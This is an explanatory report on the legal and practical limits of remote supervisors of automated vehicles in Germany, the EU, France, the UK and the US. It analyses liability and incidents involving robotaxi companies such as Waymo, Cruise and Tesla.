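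Limited automated driving is hard to reconcile with the rule that a vehicle in regular service must not need permanent monitoring, because the mode is safe only if somebody watches. The more sensible reading is that watching one manoeuvre for ten seconds is not permanent monitoring, though a strict reader could conclude that a vehicle with such a mode fails the requirement. The more sensible reading would be harder to defend if the van used the mode for several kilometres.

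Under the ordinance, the vehicle is also expected to need its supervisor only in exceptional situations, such as when a bin is misplaced. A street that is too narrow for the van's normal settings every morning is not an exceptional situation, so the van's keeper should leave it out of the operating area or obtain approval for a vehicle that can use it unaided.

### Releasing a manoeuvre and reducing a safety distance

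Neither German text mentions a supervisor reducing a safety distance, so it is open to interpretation whether the power to release a manoeuvre includes this.

The supervisor's authority arguably covers letting the van pass 25 cm closer to a bin. The supervisor may release a manoeuvre that the vehicle would not perform on its own, apparently including one that breaks a traffic rule, and the reduced clearance seems minor by comparison.

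Releasing a manoeuvre permits one movement, such as driving round a bin, whereas changing the mode reduces the margin the vehicle keeps around every object until the mode ends. The vehicle's ability to reject a supervisor's command gives much less protection if that command also weakens the check used to decide whether to reject it.

The approval rules support the same conclusion. Under the ordinance, the KBA must approve changes to an approved vehicle before anyone uses them, and it must withdraw the approval if an unauthorised change means the vehicle no longer meets its conditions. Letting an operator enter a smaller distance that nobody has tested is almost certainly such a change, whereas selecting a mode that the KBA has already examined is not.

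The general traffic rules require the vehicle to keep an appropriate distance from road users ahead at every speed and in every situation, so this distance cannot be reduced. Those rules concern following distance and don't set the gap between a van and a bin at the roadside. The constant margin in the Clausthal safe zone is mostly a design choice, and a manufacturer could apply for approval of two values.

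Limited automated driving probably has to be part of the approved vehicle before an operator may choose it. The operator may not create such a mode or change its limits. A manufacturer would have to describe the mode, analyse its hazards and test it. The manufacturer must at least simulate every dangerous scenario it has identified, using three or more sets of values for each.

The normal pass criteria require the vehicle to avoid collisions with pedestrians crossing at up to 7 km/h and cyclists crossing at up to 25 km/h. These would be hard to meet, since in the earlier example even somebody stepping out at a normal walking pace crossed the van's side clearance before its brakes began to act. The manufacturer may depart from the criteria if it justifies doing so, perhaps by allowing the mode only when the vehicle has detected nobody nearby. It would still have to account for a person hidden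 behind the bin.

The KBA can attach conditions to an approval at any time. It could limit the mode to stationary obstacles, set a maximum distance and require the operator to watch throughout. The transport ministry could also set rules for every manufacturer, since the Act lets it regulate the release of manoeuvres by ordinance.

### Remote driving under a separate ordinance

The Clausthal menu also includes remote manual driving, for which Germany has separate rules. In July 2025, the transport ministry issued the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), which creates exceptions to road traffic law for remotely driven vehicles. It came into force on 1 December 2025 and permits trials on public roads for five years, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

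Remote driving from a control centre differs from manual driving under the AFGBV, in which the driver is in the vehicle or within 6 m of it. An operator who switches from limited automated driving to remote driving stops supervising an ADS and becomes a driver. The company needs a legal basis for each mode, even though the two buttons are next to each other on the screen. Neither the Act's sections on autonomous vehicles nor the AFGBV sets out a procedure for changing from one regime to the other mid-journey.

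### The European regulation and the ISO standard

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles, and Germany accepts vehicles approved under it. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding analysis from the French transport ministry, explains that the regulation lets remote operators perform an on-board operator's tasks when it is safe, but does not let them drive the vehicle. The ADS must keep driving. Limited automated driving could fit this definition, but remote manual driving clearly doesn't.

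Under the regulation, self-checks "or/and" an operator can confirm that the cause of a stop has gone, so a manufacturer could let a car that stopped for a rain shower resume driving without involving anyone.

Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires human interaction, so it would not allow that. An operator who presses a button while the bin is still there has interacted with the system, and might satisfy the ISO wording but not the EU's, which requires confirmation that the cause has gone. To comply with both, a company would need a person to take part and a confirmed reason why the van can go.

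The EU regulation recognises that a vehicle may operate with reduced performance. DGITM notes that the manufacturer must describe how the vehicle warns an operator in such a mode. This supports the view that a degraded mode belongs in the approved design, but it does not establish when an operator may select one.

The regulation also treats planning for operator error as the manufacturer's responsibility. The approval authority must assess what happens if the operator makes a mistake or misunderstands the vehicle, or if the connection fails. The test scenarios should include an absent operator. For limited automated driving, a manufacturer would have to show what the van does if nobody is supervising it when someone should be.

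### Switzerland and France

According to Kröger and Brettin, the Swiss rules resemble Germany's when the ADS can still drive. The operator checks the manoeuvres it proposes and accepts one. If the ADS can't leave the stop by itself, only what they call a "remote driver present on site" may move the vehicle, which probably means someone beside it with a remote control. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, this could mean a long wait or a dangerous walk.

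French law defines remote intervention as activating or deactivating the system, instructing it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approving a manoeuvre it proposes, or changing the vehicle's route or stops. Operators need authorisation and a driving licence for that type of vehicle.

DGITM distinguishes an instruction from a direct command. The system must take the instruction into account, but it must also protect people and remains responsible for how it carries out the manoeuvre. The operator's action may take priority over the system's without making the operator the driver. The analysis doesn't fully explain how the system can remain responsible for safety if the operator's choice takes priority. The most plausible reading is that the operator chooses what the vehicle should do, and the system decides whether and how to do it safely.

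DGITM includes managing a change in operating mode among the functions it compares with remote intervention. It suggests, for example, that new travel times after an operator requests a different mode could count as a navigation instruction. A slower speed would affect travel times, but a smaller safety distance is a different kind of change, and the legal definition does not mention it.

France deals sensibly with remote actions that fall outside the definition but still affect safety. The company must include them in the system's safety demonstration and authorise the people who perform them. However limited automated driving is classified, the company would have to show that it is safe before anyone selects it. The ministry also describes a practice called "lending a hand", in which a person helps a secured vehicle resume its service over a limited distance and at a limited speed. The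 Clausthal mode needs the same kinds of limits.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives responsibility mainly to companies. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. On journeys without a responsible person on board, a separately licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. This operator is a company, so the person working remotely acts on its behalf.

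The Act leaves most details to regulations and does not specify who may select a degraded mode or what they must check. British regulators could still include the German right to refuse, or a similar right, in the conditions for approval. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles regulates driverless vehicles and began a major revision of its rules in 2025. Starting in July 2026, a separate state law, AB 1777, lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer receives the notice even if a remote operator's instruction led to the violation, which gives the company a reason to control what its operators can authorise. The law also lets emergency services tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area.

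The US federal government relies on manufacturers to assess their own vehicles. Kröger and Brettin contrast this with European type approval and found no detailed federal requirements for leaving a minimal risk condition (MRC). Unlike in Europe, a company can therefore offer a limited mode without prior approval from a federal authority, but it has less official guidance on how the mode should end.

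### Who answers for harm in limited mode

Suppose the operator selects limited automated driving, and the van injures a child who steps out from behind the bin. The Clausthal design makes the ADS and the operator jointly responsible in this mode, but software can't pay compensation, and liability depends on the law rather than on an engineering diagram.

In Germany, the injured child's family would normally seek compensation first from the van's keeper, often the company that runs the service, and its insurer. The keeper is liable for harm from the vehicle's operation even if it did nothing wrong. A 2026 overview by the Bundestag's research service treats the technical supervisor as a new party who may be liable and discusses a shift of liability towards manufacturers.

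The supervisor is not the driver while the ADS is driving, so rules written for drivers do not automatically apply to the supervisor. A claim against the supervisor would more naturally rest on a breach of the supervisor's own duties. The table gives examples of how fault might be divided in the case of the child.

| Party | Relevant duty in Germany | What could make it answerable |
|---|---|---|
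| Keeper | Maintain the vehicle and ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks | Liable without fault; also at fault if it gave the operator unsuitable screens |
| Manufacturer | Declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements and analyse its risks | The mode's speed was too high for its smaller safe zone |
| Technical supervisor | Release a manoeuvre only if the data allow an assessment and traffic stays safe | The child was visible before the release |
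| Separate control-centre company | Mainly set by its contract with the keeper | Too few operators for the expected calls |

More than one party may be at fault. If the child was visible on the screen and the lidar also detected them, the operator should not have released the van, and the van should have rejected the command. If nobody could have seen the child, the operator may have done nothing wrong, and the question becomes whether the manufacturer should have offered such a small clearance.

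Outsourcing the control centre doesn't free the keeper from its duties. Under the ordinance, the keeper must supply suitable rooms and computer systems for the supervisor, and show that somebody can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres at all times in the approved area. A keeper whose control centre regularly leaves vans waiting in a queue for 50 minutes would have trouble meeting that last requirement.

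### Blame without enough control

A common objection to these arrangements is that the operator becomes responsible for a situation they barely control. The operator joins after the vehicle has failed to handle the situation, sees only what its cameras transmit, and may have to stop it within a second. Kröger and Brettin doubt that handing a difficult decision from a sophisticated system to a trained person can make up for the system's shortcomings. They think errors are likely, though perhaps less so as operators gain experience. They also find the limits of the operator's work vaguely described.

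Records can help an operator show what happened. The Act requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including released manoeuvres, commands sent to the vehicle, network delay and bandwidth, and the state of the safety systems. The vehicle must record this data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and after crashes, near misses and other disruptions. An injured person who needs data for a claim can demand it from the keeper.

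The list does not include the picture on the operator's screen. A record may show that the operator released a van at 10:14:07, but not that a parked car hid a child or that the video had frozen. The control centre should store the image with the command and its time stamp, because the command and time stamp alone are much better evidence of what the operator did than of why.

Clearly defined powers also offer some protection. In Germany, the supervisor has no duty to release a manoeuvre if the data are inadequate, and the vehicle must request help early enough for the supervisor to respond. These rules work well when the vehicle can wait, but they help less once it is moving in limited automated driving, because the operator then has to notice a hazard and react.

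Strict liability protects the injured person more than the operator. The injured person or their family can obtain compensation from the vehicle's keeper without proving that anyone made a mistake, so they have less reason to pursue the operator individually. But strict liability doesn't prevent a criminal investigation or a dispute between the operator and their employer. A contract could at least provide that the company won't seek repayment from the operator for an ordinary mistake.

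The strongest reply is that the ADS is allowed to refuse an operator's command, which can prevent an injury rather than only settle who is to blame for it. If an operator releases the van while a child is in front of it, the ADS must not move the van. Applying the smaller margin only to the obstacle the operator has approved would help preserve this protection in limited automated driving. An operator who selects that mode would then be responsible for their judgement about an obstacle such as a bin, and the manufacturer would be responsible if the van failed to stop for a child it could detect.

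## What operating robotaxi services allow their remote staff to do

Most companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States say they use an arrangement like the one in German law, in which a person suggests or approves a manoeuvre and the ADS decides whether to carry it out. Tesla also lets its staff drive the car slowly when nothing else works.

The most detailed public account of what remote staff can do comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey, who sent them questions in February 2026 and had all their replies by the end of March. Lawyers or government relations specialists signed six of the letters, so they show how each company wants lawmakers to understand its design. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, describes some of the strictest limits. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's remote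 specialists can only give information or advice, and the lorry acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct movement and its speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a lorry requests it | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the vehicle to move or stop | None |
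| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards, restart its systems, drive it as a last resort | Takeover at up to 2 mph, driving at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team may prompt a short move onto the shoulder | 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |

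The next table adds delay figures that several companies gave in reply to follow-up questions, as reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | Locations | Staff on duty | One-way network delay | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | Undisclosed | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Undisclosed |
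| Motional | Las Vegas | Undisclosed | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Undisclosed |
| Nuro | United States, cities undisclosed | Undisclosed | 200 ms | Undisclosed |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | About 70 | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | "A matter of seconds" |
| Zoox | Several US centres, cities undisclosed | Undisclosed | Worst case 333 ms, average undisclosed | Undisclosed |

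The companies' delay figures are hard to compare. Waymo counts the time it takes to transmit information between the car and the agent. The other companies do not say whether their figures include delays from the camera, the video encoding and the operator's screen, which together were far longer than the network delay in the Luxembourg measurements.

Markey's office treats the wide range of delays as a serious risk. This concern is fair for Tesla, whose staff may steer and which gave no figure for its delay. It is less convincing when an agent answers a question about a stationary car, because the agent's response time matters far more than a fifth of a second of network delay. May Mobility also blocks expired commands, a sensible safeguard against late permissions, but it does not say how long a command stays valid.

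### Moving a stopped car at 2 or 10 mph

Tesla's operators must exhaust the other options before they drive a car remotely. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and only if the ADS grants access. The software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla allows remote driving so that it can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew.

The car checks the connection and its own systems before it accepts any command. This is sensible, but it may block commands in some of the cases where they would be most useful. For example, a car that has stopped in a live lane because a camera has failed needs to move urgently but may well fail the check. Tesla's letter does not specify which faults the check tolerates.

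Waymo has a much narrower tool for a similar problem. When a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph with fixed steering angles. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It has few possible uses at present because Waymo stopped driving on US freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

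Waymo says it has no remote drivers. By Shi and colleagues' test, that is true only if the ADS plans the movement itself instead of passing the steering angle straight to the controllers.

Assuming half a second of delay and the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier table of stopping distances, the car needs about 10 m to stop from 10 mph but only 1.5 m from 2 mph. But a 10 m move takes about 11 seconds at 2 mph, and the car may spend most of that time in the lane. Waymo's 2 mph limit suits a car that is almost on the shoulder, while Tesla's 10 mph limit would be more useful for one that has further to go.

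### No company describes a limited mode

None of the seven letters describes a mode like limited automated driving, though May Mobility's comes closest. Its agents may approve a choice that "may take it outside of its pre-approved driving behavior", which could include passing a bin more closely than usual. But the company does not mention safety distances, and the agent approves a particular choice rather than a period of driving. The ADS can still reject, adjust or delay that choice.

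The absence of a limited automated driving mode from a public letter is weak evidence that no company has one, because Waymo and others withheld their internal limits as confidential. Still, Waymo seems unlikely to have one, because the mode requires an agent to stay with one car. Waymo says that an exchange between an agent and a car typically lasts a few seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

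An agent at Waymo, Zoox or Motional could therefore suggest a path past the bin at the narrow gap. If the path left less room than the ADS requires, the ADS would presumably reject it, and the car would have to find another route or wait for a field crew. A Tesla operator might be able to drive the car through. The Clausthal mode falls between suggesting a path and driving the car remotely.

Better software may make that option less necessary. In 2022, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. They now account for about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. The share could also have fallen because other requests became more common, but to explain the whole drop, those requests would have to be about 140 times as frequent as before. Motional's cars can probably now get round many of the obstacles that used to stop them.

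### San Francisco: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, apparently because the dark lights confused them, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

Waymo gave a different explanation a few days after the failure. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, replies came late, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. The explanation did not include the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't check how much of the trouble the backlog caused.

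The long delay came from the queue. The network was not the main problem, since a car at a junction can wait another quarter of a second. Nothing suggests that agents gave wrong answers, and if Waymo is right, the cars could mostly handle the junctions.

The queue formed because Waymo had its cars request approval for something they could often do alone. When one signal is broken, the request delays the car by a few seconds and gives a person the chance to notice an officer directing traffic. In a blackout, cars all over the city send requests to the same small group of people.

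Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic signals more decisively. It also said it would adapt its rules for confirmation requests to its larger fleet. Both changes let the car make more decisions without a remote agent. They should shorten the queue of requests, but the automated driving system will then have to detect an officer directing traffic without an agent's help.

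Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can relieve them by bringing in more people, transferring sessions to another centre or reducing the number of robotaxis in service. Reducing the fleet works best when the load builds gradually, and helps less if the cars already on the road all request help within a few minutes.

### Wuhan: a failure the vehicles shared

In 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China. Because they stopped together, the cause was almost certainly something they all depended on, such as a software version, a network or a central server. In San Francisco, the common cause was a failure of the city's power supply, and Waymo's cars could still drive.

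If the network or a server had failed, remote staff could have done very little, whatever their formal powers, because their commands would not have reached the vehicles. If the connection worked but the driving software had failed, they could have examined the vehicles but should not have released any until they understood the fault. A simultaneous stop on this scale is not evidence that an individual operator made a mistake. Ordinary network delay is also an unlikely cause, because it would slow the vehicles' requests without stopping all the vehicles at once.

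If only a remote person can end a stop, every stopped vehicle stays in place when the remote service fails. Letting the vehicles restart by themselves would be a poor solution, since the fault might be in their software. The company needs people who can reach the vehicles on foot, and each vehicle should leave the traffic lane before it stops if it still can.

### Cruise: a car that moved again too soon

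On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to the order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspending the company's permits, the Cruise car braked, hit her and came to a complete stop. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

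The main error was in the vehicle, not in an operator's judgement or a late command. Cruise reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the ADS had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The ADS therefore tried to move the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

The error did much more harm because Cruise's car was allowed to end its own stop after a collision without anyone's approval. Under the Clausthal rule, it would have waited for an operator, who might then have discovered where the pedestrian was, though outward-facing cameras may not show a person under the car. The low speed did not protect her, because no speed is safe when someone is underneath. The car reached about 11 km/h, roughly the same speed as the van in the earlier examples of limited automated driving.

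California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the DMV found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The response to a Waymo crash in Santa Monica followed a better sequence. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the crash. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old hurried into the road between waiting cars near a school. A Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked, hit the child and stopped in its lane. The child, who reported minor injuries, walked to the kerb. An agent in Michigan called the emergency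 services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

The car did not move until a person directed it, as the Clausthal design would require. The NTSB does not describe what the agent checked before directing it. The car may not have needed the agent, because Waymo's letter says its ADS pulls over, with or without confirmation from an operator, after detecting a collision. Waymo does not explain how the car makes sure that nobody is underneath it, which is a serious omission after the Cruise crash.

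### Austin: a wrong answer from a remote agent

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop signs extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

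The agent's answer was wrong, but the investigators have not yet established why. Markey's office suggests that the picture may have been old or that the agent may not have had a US driving licence, but neither explanation fits the known facts well. The bus's signs were still out when the car set off, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them. The agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo's agents with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The agent may have misread an unclear picture or been influenced by the traffic driving past, but these are also guesses.

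Waymo's software had a separate problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its sign. Waymo had installed an update by mid-November 2025. In the January case, the car stopped correctly and its uncertainty triggered a request for help, but a person then gave it the wrong information.

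The question also gave the agent more authority than its wording suggests. The agent seemed only to be describing a bus, but answering "No" let the car proceed. Waymo emphasises that its ADS refuses unsafe suggestions, and the ADS might well have refused a path with a child in it. It is harder for the ADS to reject a false fact, because it uses that fact to decide what is safe and legal. All seven companies claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office is right that this case casts doubt on the claim. Koopman's example of the robotaxi that ran a red light in 2024 also casts doubt on it.

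A safer rule could require a second agent to confirm a "no", because that answer lets the car pass a place where children may be crossing. One agent would be enough for a "yes", which keeps the car where it is. Requiring a second agent would add to the workload, and two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake. But a school bus usually moves on soon, so waiting would delay the car only briefly.

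By late January 2026, Waymo had received at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin, including at least four since the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were operating, and Waymo had refused. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported a further case on 25 March.

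In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wants to know whether the software update failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it, as The Straits Times reported. These accounts do not give the number of cases in which a remote agent had answered a question, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the car missed the signals and how often a person did.

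### What the companies have not published

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote staff had contributed to. Motional reported none. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the lorries, Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with the regulator, and Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Waymo's letter of 17 February does not mention the wrong answer in Austin five weeks earlier.

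Staffing figures are weak evidence of how much the cars depend on people. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent and 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. Agents working without pause could handle roughly one request per mile driven if each answer took 10 seconds, or one every 11 miles if each took two minutes. The actual request rate could be anywhere below these limits.

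Even a published rate would need a clear definition. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent replies, so the company could count requests, answers, or answers that changed what the car did, and the three totals would differ widely. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not material to how well its automated driving system performs. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the number of requests, but it does not apply to publishing how many answers were wrong.

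In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. Its auditors visited a site, examined the training and confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance and definition of remote assistance. The audit is stronger evidence than Waymo's word alone, but its published description includes no error rate, and agents who complete the approved training can still give wrong answers.

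The most important missing figure is how often an ADS rejects a wrong answer from remote staff. A company could measure this in a simulator by giving the ADS wrong answers and unsafe paths. Waymo checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, so it may already have part of the result.

Senator Edward J. Markey urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was preparing a bill with rules on delay, qualifications, staff locations and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo must already have some of the data for such reports, because it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which requires recording at least some mistakes.
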